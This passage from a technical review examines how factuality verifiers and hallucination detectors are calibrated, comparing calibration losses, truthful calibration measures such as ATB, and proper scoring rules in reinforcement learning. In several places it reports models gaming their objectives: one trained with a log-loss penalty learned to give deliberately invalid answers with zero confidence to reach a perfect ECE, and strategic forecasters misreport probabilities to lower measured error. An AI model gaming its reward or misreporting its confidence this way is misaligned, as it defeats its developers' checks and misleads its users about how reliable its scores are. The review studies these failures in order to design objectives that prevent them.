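SNLI and ANLI matter most for verifiers, since deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis is close to deciding whether a document supports a claim. Adding expected squared difference to temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.3 percentage points on SNLI and 0.7 on ANLI, but also lowered accuracy by 0.9 and 1.4 points. The ECE gains are small, and ANLI's test set of 3,200 pairs is too small to measure a 0.7-point difference reliably. On ANLI, using a calibration loss without temperature scaling left the model's probabilities almost useless.

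The case for calibration losses is stronger on images. On CIFAR-100, Karandikar and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.1 percent with cross-entropy and 5.4 percent after temperature scaling. Soft-binned ECE added to focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples, reached 2.3 percent with almost the same accuracy. Focal loss alone accounted for much of this, at 4.7 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best result with soft-binned ECE was 1.9 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for temperature scaling alone. (These figures use a squared version of ECE and aren't comparable with those in the table.)

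A calibration loss may also preserve more high scores than temperature scaling does. On IMDB, temperature scaling left 12 percent of predictions above 0.99 confidence, while MMCE left 19 percent, and both groups were more than 99 percent accurate. A verifier that sends doubtful claims to human reviewers would then send fewer of them.

Training for calibration could help on unfamiliar data too. Karandikar and colleagues found that such training beat temperature scaling on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, though no single loss was always best. When Yoon and colleagues applied temperature scaling to all their models, only expected squared difference kept a slight advantage over cross-entropy on corrupted images. Bohdal and colleagues lowered the average ECE on 22 held-out image corruptions from 13.8 to 9.4 percent by tuning label smoothing on other corruptions. A verifier's developer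 could likewise tune on several subjects and test on another, but it is hard to predict from results on corrupted images how well that would work.

### Uses on verifiers since 2024

No developer of a fact-checking model or hallucination detector appears to have published results from training it on ECE or on one of the smooth substitutes above. The closest work is *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024), which trains a confidence score for a language model's answers from its internal activations, using what its developers call an "ECE loss." They use cross-validation on the training data to get a confidence estimate for each answer, sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, and replace each right-or-wrong label with the accuracy of its bin. If 70 percent of the answers in a bin are right, the training target for every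 answer in that bin, right or wrong, is 0.70.

This loss avoids the problem of hard bins because the targets stay fixed while the model learns. It is similar to histogram binning, except that the model learns to reproduce the binned values from its activations. It does not minimize ECE directly.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related loss to fine-tune chatbots on multiple-choice questions. The method alternates between using bins to estimate the probability of each option and training the model to match those estimates under squared error. It calibrates the model's own answers rather than its judgment of someone else's claims.

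Work on hallucination detection has used ECE only to evaluate detectors or has calibrated their scores afterward. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) adjusts scores to calibrate them within overlapping groups of inputs. *HalluScan* (2026) compared detectors on 600 responses and found an ECE of 0.368 for one based on textual entailment. That detector put 74 percent of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the response contained a hallucination. The result shows a need for better calibration, but not whether a calibration loss would provide it, because the detector's developers had not trained it for calibration.

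Recent results from other fields are mixed. *h-calibration* (2025) tried fitting a post-training adjustment with binned ECE on CIFAR-10. Test ECE did not improve significantly for either of two networks, and for one of them it did not fall even though training ECE did. In *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (2024), using ECE directly as the loss for such an adjustment made training unstable until the researchers added further constraints. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) fits its adjustment with soft-binned ECE, but also smooths the absolute value because the standard version oscillated late in training.

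The formulas do not require true-or-false labels. A developer could replace y with a human probability estimate, such as 0.7, and the loss would then measure calibration against such estimates instead of the facts. No published work seems to have tested this on a text verifier either.

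## Why the lowest calibration error can reward uninformative scores

The scores with the lowest measured ECE are often not the best ones, so smoother losses and larger batches would not make ECE a safe training target. Suppose a verifier scores each claim with its true probability, meaning the share of true claims among all the claims that the verifier can't tell apart. Giving every claim the same score instead will usually lower the measured ECE, even though it discards everything the verifier had learned about individual claims.

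*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error, at least approximately. It shows that ECE and several alternatives are not truthful when a forecaster makes predictions one at a time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that such measures are also not truthful when all the scores are fixed before anyone sees the answers, as in an ordinary test of a verifier, and proposes a measure that is.

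### Two claims

Suppose two independent claims have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of being true. A verifier could give them scores that match those probabilities or score both at 0.5. If every score value has its own bin, the matching scores put the claims in separate bins. The share of true claims in each bin is then 0 or 1, so the gap between that share and the score is at least 0.4. Scoring both claims at 0.5 puts them in the same bin, where the gap is zero if exactly one of them is true.

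| Which claims are true | Probability | ECE of 0.6 and 0.4 | ECE of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected ECE | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The honest scores have twice the expected ECE, and their ECE is not lower in any row. Yet both sets of scores are calibrated. Over many such pairs, 60 percent of the claims scored at 0.6 would be true, 40 percent of those scored at 0.4, and half of those scored at 0.5. The difference in ECE comes entirely from chance in a small sample. Even miscalibrated scores can have a lower expected ECE than the honest ones. If the verifier gives both claims 0.6, its expected ECE is 0.29, although only half of such claims are true.

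### Larger test sets

Hartline and colleagues generalize the example by spreading the true probabilities evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest scores are then all different, and if each has its own bin, every gap is at least 1/3, however many claims there are. A constant score of 0.5 puts all the claims in one bin, and its expected ECE shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of claims. With 1,000 claims, the expected ECE is about 0.48 for the honest scores and about 0.013 for the constant score.

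In practice, each bin holds many claims, which makes the problem much smaller than it is with a separate bin for each of 1,000 claims. With ten bins of equal width, the honest scores fall into four of them and have an expected ECE of about 0.025, still nearly twice the constant score's 0.013. Even a slightly miscalibrated constant score of 0.51 would average about 0.015. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chance error depends on the number of claims, n, and the number of bins, m. It is proportional to √(m/n) for honest scores and to √(1/n) for a constant score. The difference is negligible with 100,000 claims, but it can be large in a training batch of 128.

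Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every score with the average score never raises ECE on any dataset, however the scores are binned. With a constant score, ECE is the gap between the average score and the overall share of true claims. When claims are spread over several bins, overestimates in one bin can't cancel underestimates in another, so ECE is the same or higher. Giving all 100 claims in the earlier example their average score would halve ECE. The theorem also applies to smooth calibration error and distance to calibration, two newer measures designed to avoid the sudden jumps of binned ECE.

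### Averaged two-bin calibration error

The truthful measure that Hartline and colleagues propose is called averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It divides the claims into two groups at a cutoff q, one with scores below q and one with scores of q or more. In each group, it adds up the differences between score and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of claims, and averages the result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1:

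$$\mathrm{ATB}=\underset{q}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\Bigl(\sum_{s_i<q}(s_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{s_i\ge q}(s_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

ATB has no bin boundaries to choose, and a small change in the scores changes it only slightly. It also meets two usual requirements for a calibration measure. As the test set grows, its expected value goes to zero for a calibrated verifier (completeness) but not for a miscalibrated one (soundness).

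The proof that ATB is truthful starts with a single group of claims, G. Let p be the true probability of each claim. The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in G}(s_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in G}(s_i-p_i)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in G}p_i(1-p_i)$$

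The last sum is the part due to chance. Every claim belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so adding the groups together counts each claim's variance once, wherever the cutoff is. Changing the scores can move claims between groups but can't change this total. The other part is never negative and is zero when every score equals the true probability, so no other scores can have a lower expected ATB.

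In the two-claim example, each outcome has a variance of 0.24, so the honest scores have an expected ATB of (0.24 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.12. Two scores of 0.5 also get 0.12, because one is 0.1 too low and the other 0.1 too high, and they are always in the same group, so these errors cancel. Two scores of 0.6 get 0.13.

The usual squared version of ECE is not truthful because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of claims in the bin. Chance then adds more error when the claims are spread over more bins, which favors merging them into fewer bins. In the example, this measure is 0.24 for the honest scores and 0.12 for two scores of 0.5. Equal-mass bins remove the advantage of merging because every bin's squared total is divided by the same number. Hartline and colleagues show that squared ECE with such bins is also truthful, as long as tied scores are split between bins at random. Switching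 to this version is a small change for a developer who already uses equal-mass bins.

MMCE, one of the training losses from the previous section, is closely related to ATB. Two claims fall on the same side of a random cutoff with probability 1 − |s_i − s_j|. Replacing the exponential factor in the formula for squared MMCE with this probability gives ATB. A similar argument shows that squared MMCE is also truthful when the outcomes are independent.

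Independence is a strong assumption, because factual claims from one answer or document are often true or false together. Suppose the second claim in the example is the negation of the first, so that exactly one is true. The honest scores of 0.6 and 0.4 then have an expected ATB of 0.024, while two scores of 0.5 always get 0. A test set that pairs claims with their negations would again favor the uninformative scores.

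### How little informative scores gain

ATB removes the incentive to misreport, but it barely rewards a verifier for telling claims apart. In the two-claim example, the constant score ties with the honest ones because 0.5 is exactly the average of the two true probabilities. A developer would normally know only the base rate b of the population from which the test claims come. By chance, the average true probability of N sampled claims will differ a little from b. The expected square of that difference is the variance of the true probabilities divided by N, and this is the whole penalty for giving every claim the base rate:

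$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(b)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(p)]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{N}$$

Consider 1,000 claims whose true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, with a variance of 0.0093. The expected ATB is 0.000241 for honest scores and 0.000250 for a constant score of 0.5. Chance typically moves the constant score's ATB by about 0.00035 from one test set to another, which is nearly 40 times the difference between the two expected values. A larger test set wouldn't make the difference easier to detect, because the difference and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/N. ATB does detect miscalibration, since a constant score of 0.6 on the same claims would have an expected ATB of about 0.010.

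Hartline and colleagues prove that a calibrated verifier's expected ATB equals its expected Brier score divided by N. The Brier score is not a complete calibration measure, since it stays well above zero for a calibrated verifier whose claims are uncertain. But its penalty for the constant score stays at 0.0093 as the test set grows, while the noise shrinks, so a proper scoring rule rewards informative scores better. Minimizing only ATB could still produce a verifier that gives every claim nearly the same score.

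### Verifiers with several labels

Some verifiers choose between labels such as "supported," "refuted" and "not enough evidence." Lu and colleagues extend the variance argument to this case. They measure the squared error for each label separately and average the results. The average is truthful as long as the choice of bins doesn't depend on the outcomes.

Many researchers, including E-BART's developers, measure only the confidence in the top label. This creates a different problem because the scores also determine which label is on top. Suppose each claim has a 1/2 probability of being supported, 1/3 of being refuted and 1/6 of lacking evidence. A verifier that reports these probabilities picks "supported" with a confidence of 0.50 and is right half the time. A second verifier gives all three labels 1/3 and breaks the tie by picking "refuted." It is right a third of the time, so it is also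 calibrated. Applying a truthful binary measure to these confidences gives the first verifier an expected error of 0.25/N and the second 0.22/N, because outcomes with a probability of 1/3 vary less than those with a probability of 1/2.

Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong top labels, divided by N. The expected errors become 0.75/N for the honest verifier and 0.89/N for the other. The added term is at most 1/N, so it approaches zero as the test set grows.

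They also prove that, among calibrated predictors, a more informative one never has a higher expected error on a truthful measure. One predictor is more informative than another if blurring or randomizing its scores can reproduce the other's. To see whether this matters in practice, they saved many versions of a small image classifier over 40 training runs and temperature-scaled each version. The table shows the rank correlation between a version's error rate and its calibration error on 5,000 test images. A positive correlation means more accurate versions tended to have lower calibration error.

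| Calibration measure | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE of the top label | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Corrected measure for the top label | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Truthful measure for each label | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With ordinary ECE, more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depending on the choice of bins. The per-label measure gave nearly the same ranking throughout, but the corrected top-label measure was much less stable. These measures also agree with accuracy partly by construction, because a calibrated predictor's expected error on them is a proper scoring rule divided by N. Lu and colleagues warn that their ranking results may not hold for badly calibrated predictors, which they say likely include language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

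### Predictions made in sequence

If a verifier learns whether each claim was true before it scores the next, it can use later scores to offset calibration error that arose by chance. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with blocks of three claims. The first is a coin flip, the second is always false and the third is always true, so honest scores are 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic verifier also scores the first claim at 0.5. If that claim turns out to be true, the verifier gives 0.5 to the false second claim as well. If it turns out to be false, the verifier gives 0.5 to the true third claim instead.

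Exactly half of the claims with a score of 0.5 are then true, and ECE is zero. Over 100 blocks, the honest scores have an expected ECE of about 0.013, because the coin flips rarely split evenly. The strategic verifier reaches zero ECE by giving 0.5 to 100 claims that it can classify correctly, which worsens its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

To discourage this, Haghtalab and colleagues average the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the predictions. A forecaster can't tell which past errors will be in a given subset, so it gains little by compensating for them. With this measure, honest predictions have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

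Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the outcomes are independent. They illustrate this with a case like the following. Each of the first 20 claims has a 0.5 probability of being true, and the next 20 are certainly true. About once in a million times, the first 20 all turn out to be false. If the verifier then gives the next 20 their true probability of 1, its record contains 20 false claims at 0.5 and 20 true ones at 1, which looks miscalibrated. If it keeps giving 0.5, half of the 40 claims at 0.5 are true, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that can detect miscalibration will give the second record a lower error. The two strategies give the same scores in every other case, so the one that misreports the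 probabilities has the lower expected error.

This illustration assumes that the order of the claims doesn't affect the measure. The full proof avoids this assumption by changing a calibrated record one claim at a time until it is miscalibrated. The error has to rise at some step, which gives a situation where misreporting lowers the error.

The practical effect may be tiny, because the guaranteed gain from misreporting shrinks exponentially as the number of claims grows. Gokul and colleagues construct measures that are extremely close to truthful. They subtract an allowance for chance from smooth calibration error, replace any negative result with zero and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to a verifier that scores a fixed test set without feedback, the setting Hartline and colleagues designed ATB for.

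### The best-calibrated detector in HalluScan

*HalluScan* shows that choosing a detector by its ECE can select a nearly uninformative one. Of the six hallucination detectors in the benchmark, semantic entropy had by far the lowest ECE but was barely better than guessing at separating hallucinated responses from correct ones. This method samples five answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups, with a wide spread taken as a sign of hallucination.

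| Detector | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Textual entailment | 0.368 | 0.584 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.390 | 0.688 |
| Another model as judge (reversed) | 0.392 | 0.510 |
| Search followed by entailment (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.454 |

The benchmark's developer found that three detectors tended to score correct responses higher than hallucinated ones, and replaced each of their scores with 1 minus the score. This can change ECE a great deal, since it turns a 0.9 into a 0.1, although *HalluScan* states that it has no effect on calibration. The developer also decided to reverse the scores after seeing results on the same 600 responses, so 0.083 may be too favorable.

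Even so, a constant score would have had a lower ECE. About 56.5 percent of the responses contained hallucinations, so a detector that returned 0.565 every time would have had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Scores could have been both calibrated and informative on this data. The hallucination rate was 93 percent on TruthfulQA, 74 percent on Natural Questions (real search queries), and 2.5 percent on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Giving each response the rate for its dataset would have produced an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of about 0.91, far higher than the AUROC of any of the six detectors.

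Among the detectors, the model's rating of its own answer is a better starting point than semantic entropy, even though its ECE is nearly five times as high. Platt scaling could lower the self-rating's ECE without reducing its AUROC, but it couldn't make semantic entropy any better at ranking responses.

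## Training with proper scoring rules

A constant score can have a lower expected ECE than the true probabilities, but it can't have a better expected score under a proper scoring rule. The two most common proper scoring rules are the Brier score and log loss, also called cross-entropy, which most classifiers already minimize. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and learns from a reward, which often depends only on whether the answer was correct. That reward isn't proper, and it makes models overconfident.

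### Why the true probability is the best score

Suppose a claim is true with probability p and a verifier gives it the score s. The squared error is (1 − s)² if the claim is true and s² if it is false, so the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2=(s-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on s, and the term before it is zero only when s equals p, so their sum is lowest there. The expected log loss, −p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), is also lowest when s equals p, because it has the same form as the loss that Chen and colleagues used to fit human estimates, with p in place of the estimate.

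Now suppose the model answers "true" with probability s and "false" otherwise, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

$$ps+(1-p)(1-s)=(1-p)+(2p-1)s$$

This is linear in s, so if p is above 0.5, the expected reward keeps rising until s reaches 1, whether the claim is 51 or 99 percent likely to be true. The table shows the expected values for a claim with a 0.7 probability of being true.

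| Score | Brier score | Log loss | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.70 |

If the model instead states its confidence as a number next to its answer, the reward for correctness doesn't depend on that number, so nothing in the training keeps the number accurate.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

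Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward. Their model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. This trains the model's confidence in its own answer, not its judgment of a claim that someone else has made.

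When a model chooses its own answers, its expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, provided it states its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This is above 0 for any answer with a chance of being correct, so the model would do worse by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which avoids the penalty but earns a reward of 0.

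With log loss as the penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer pays better. An honest attempt pays only if p is above about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule S works in such a reward only if

$$S(q,1)-S(q,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }q$$

where λ is the bonus for a correct answer, and S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the penalties at confidence q when the answer is correct and when it is wrong. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For log loss it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. A larger bonus narrows the range in which cheating pays but never eliminates it.

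One experiment compared log loss with the Brier penalty on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With log loss, the model learned to do this nearly every time, for an accuracy of 0 and a perfect ECE of 0. With the Brier penalty, it guessed properly and reached 34.4 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the log-loss version did not collapse this way and was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

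Without the bonus for correctness, a model trained on the Brier penalty alone collapsed on ordinary questions too, giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. A verifier can't exploit this loophole because it doesn't write the claims and can't make them false, so its developers can use either scoring rule without a bonus.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar datasets, including trivia, math and graduate-level science.

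| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a classifier trained on log loss | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a classifier trained on the Brier score | 63.0% | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.33 |
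| Reward for correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. Its ECE of 0.03 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on 1,000 questions. On unfamiliar data, its ECE was the lowest of the five, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, still far too large to treat the scores as probabilities.

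Of the models in this experiment, the classifiers are closest to factuality verifiers. Each is a second 7-billion-parameter model that takes a question and the first model's response and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Both were fairly well calibrated on HotpotQA but much worse elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems, both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10 on math, the same as the combined reward. On unfamiliar data, the log-loss classifier's ECE rose to 0.33 and the Brier classifier's to 0.27, so neither scoring rule generalized better in both experiments. The derivation shows that a proper scoring rule favors the true probabilities for claims in the training data, but it doesn't cover other claims.

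The model rewarded only for correctness put almost all its confidence values between 0.9 and 1. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, because it happened to answer about 90 percent of them correctly. A test on that dataset alone would have missed the problem.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the model trained on the combined reward still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The improvement also varied by model. With OLMo-2, another 7-billion-parameter model, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness alone. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

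*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when both goals share one objective, and proposes training the two separately. This is compatible with the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which shows that the best possible output satisfies both goals but doesn't show that training will reach it. The small loss of accuracy on HotpotQA suggests that any conflict there was mild.

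### Log loss with a changed scale

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used a proper scoring rule to train a verifier of math and programming solutions. Their "explanatory verifier" is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a problem and two proposed solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. Dividing the rating by 10 gives a number r between 0 and 1. To keep the logarithm from becoming infinite, they convert r before computing the reward:

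$$\hat p=0.1+0.8\,r,\qquad R=y\log\hat p+(1-y)\log(1-\hat p)$$

Here y is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The log reward is highest when the converted value p̂ equals the true probability, but users see the rating r. If a solution has a 0.7 probability of being correct, the best rating solves 0.1 + 0.8r = 0.7, which gives r = 0.75. For a probability of 0.3, the best rating is 0.25. Every solution with a probability of 0.9 or more should get 10 out of 10.

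The reward therefore trains the verifier to give overconfident ratings. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a verifier that maximized this reward would have an ECE of 0.05. Using p̂ instead of r would correct the ratings between the extremes. But no formula could distinguish a solution that is 91 percent likely to be correct from one that is 99.9 percent likely, because both get a 10.

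Garg and colleagues chose log loss because they found that squared error often pushed ratings to the extremes. Expected squared error, like expected log loss, is lowest at the true probability, so any such effect must come from the training process. Their own conversion, however, makes even the ideal ratings more extreme. Their main evidence of calibration is that training moved the ratings of correct and incorrect solutions further apart and made them more consistent, which shows better ranking rather than better calibration.

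When they added programming problems, many ratings clustered around 5. They took this as a sign that the problems were too hard for the allowed length of reasoning, so they raised the limit and removed the hardest problems. But if about half the solutions are correct, 5 is also the best rating for a verifier that can't tell which ones, so some of the clustering may have correctly expressed uncertainty.

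### Combining the two scoring rules

Some developers train on the sum of log loss and the Brier score. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) do this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that routes court documents. They reason that log loss strongly corrects confident mistakes, while the bounded Brier score keeps a few mislabeled examples from dominating.

Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.99 to a claim labeled false. The slope of the loss with respect to the verifier's raw output is 0.99 for log loss and 0.02 for the Brier score. Log loss therefore pushes the score down about 50 times as strongly, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong. Adding the two losses only partly protects against bad labels, because the log loss is still there. With log loss alone, the slope for this claim is about twice the slope for a claim scored at 0.5, and with the sum it is about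 1.3 times as large.

In *Visual Jev Rewards*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from the combination. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check generated images against reference pictures by answering questions such as whether the person from one picture is holding the dog from another. The model imitates the interface of Jev, a commercial decision model. They trained it on 2,477 questions labeled yes or no.

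| Training | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 82.05% | 0.1332 |
| Cross-entropy | 96.15% | 0.0356 |
| Cross-entropy plus Brier score | 95.73% | 0.0391 |

The two trained versions differ in accuracy by only 4 of the 936 test questions, so the Brier term probably made little difference. There was no strong reason to expect a difference, since both losses are lowest at the same probabilities. Li and colleagues also warn that a lower Brier score doesn't by itself show better calibration.

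*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used the same sum with probabilities as targets. If several people had labeled a question, the target was their vote shares. If the evidence was missing, the target gave every option the same probability.

Their results show that models trained with the same proper scoring rules can still differ considerably in ECE. On 10,027 test questions, mostly from sources absent from the training data, SanSi was 72.0 percent accurate with an ECE of 0.093. A more conventional model trained on the same data with the same loss had a lower ECE, 0.069, but was only 58.4 percent accurate. SanSi runs its input through the same layers eight times, and its ECE was lowest after the third pass, at 0.082. After that, its confidence kept rising although most answers had stopped changing.

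### A reward that follows the Brier score

Reinforcement learning can also minimize the Brier score directly. Suppose a model assigns a probability s_k to each option k and picks one at random according to these probabilities. Instead of 1 or 0, it receives

$$r_k=c_k-s_k$$

where c_k is 1 if option k is correct and 0 if it is not. Antunes and colleagues credit the method to an open reimplementation of Jev and give a short derivation. The standard update treats the reward as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of ln s_k, which is the gradient of s_k divided by s_k. The model picks option k with probability s_k, so the average update is

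$$\sum_k s_k\,(c_k-s_k)\,\frac{\nabla s_k}{s_k}=\sum_k (c_k-s_k)\,\nabla s_k=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_k (c_k-s_k)^2$$

The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the options, so the model's average update follows half the negative gradient of that score. With only "true" and "false" as options, the sum counts the same squared error twice, so half of it equals the squared difference between the model's score and the outcome.

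For example, suppose a claim is true and the verifier's score is 0.6. Picking "true" gets a reward of 0.4, which makes "true" more likely, and picking "false" gets −0.4, which makes "false" less likely. Both updates raise the score, with an average slope of 0.8, the same as with the Brier score. If similar claims are true with probability p, the average slope is 2(p − s), which is zero when the score s equals p. With the usual reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, the average slope is 2p − 1 at every score, so if p is above 0.5, training pushes the score to 1.

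Antunes and colleagues don't use this method, because minimizing the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum without the noise from random picks. Reinforcement learning is necessary if the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right. For instance, an office that sends a document to the wrong department doesn't find out which one was correct. This limitation rarely matters for a true-or-false verifier, since learning that one verdict is wrong shows that the other is right. But reinforcement learning is still useful for a verifier that writes out its reasoning, because ordinary gradients can't pass through randomly chosen words.

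### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning already uses a proper scoring rule, because it minimizes cross-entropy on labeled examples. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 commonsense questions or 500 content-moderation decisions, and used the probability of the chosen answer's token as the confidence. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

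| Test | Accuracy, supervised | ECE, supervised | Accuracy, reinforcement | ECE, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, familiar | 79.1% | 8.8% | 81.8% | 17.0% |
| Science questions, unfamiliar | 89.8% | 4.8% | 92.8% | 6.7% |
| Moderation, familiar | 87.5% | 5.3% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Moderation, unfamiliar | 86.2% | 8.3% | 87.8% | 12.2% |

Across the three sizes and four tests, supervised training gave the lower ECE in all 12 comparisons, and reinforcement learning gave the higher accuracy in 11.

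However, the models in this comparison differed in more than their training method. Those trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning before answering, while the supervised ones answered immediately. Even before this training, 95 to 99.9 percent of the answers that followed reasoning had a probability above 0.99. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92 percent of the time and was again almost certain. The token's probability mainly measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

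Their remedy is to train the answer token with cross-entropy. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen answer if it is correct, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. This lowered ECE on familiar moderation decisions from 11.0 to 7.1 percent, but the targets favor overconfidence. With two options and an answer that is 70 percent likely to be correct, the average target for that answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

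*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) made a similar comparison on seven tasks, using the same training data for each method. For open-ended questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No," which is close to what a verifier does. Average ECE was 0.163 before training. Supervised training lowered it to 0.034, reinforcement learning to 0.135, and direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) to 0.117. Supervised training also had the highest average accuracy, 82.0 percent.

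Reinforcement learning can give better calibration than supervised training if the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate each sentence of a long answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The reward was based on log loss, with graded factuality scores between 0 and 1 as targets. In one test, the models rated fixed texts, as a verifier would. On text about topics from the same source as the training data, ECE was 15.2 percent after supervised training and 2.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On biographies, the figures were 25.8 and 4.2 percent. GPT-4o had graded the test sentences against web pages, so these figures measure agreement with its grades, including its mistakes.

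The supervised model probably did badly because of how it learned and reported its ratings. Cross-entropy treats each rating as a separate word, so if the correct rating is 10, a 9 counts as no closer than a 0. For one accurate sentence, the supervised model's most likely ratings were 10, 0 and 1, in that order, while the reinforcement-learning model's were 10, 9 and 8. The researchers also used only the most likely rating. If 60 percent of similar sentences deserve a 10 and 40 percent a 0, a perfectly trained supervised model will report 10, although the average is 6. Averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as *Always Tell Me The Odds* does with its bins, would avoid this error.

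## One verifier across many datasets: Jev

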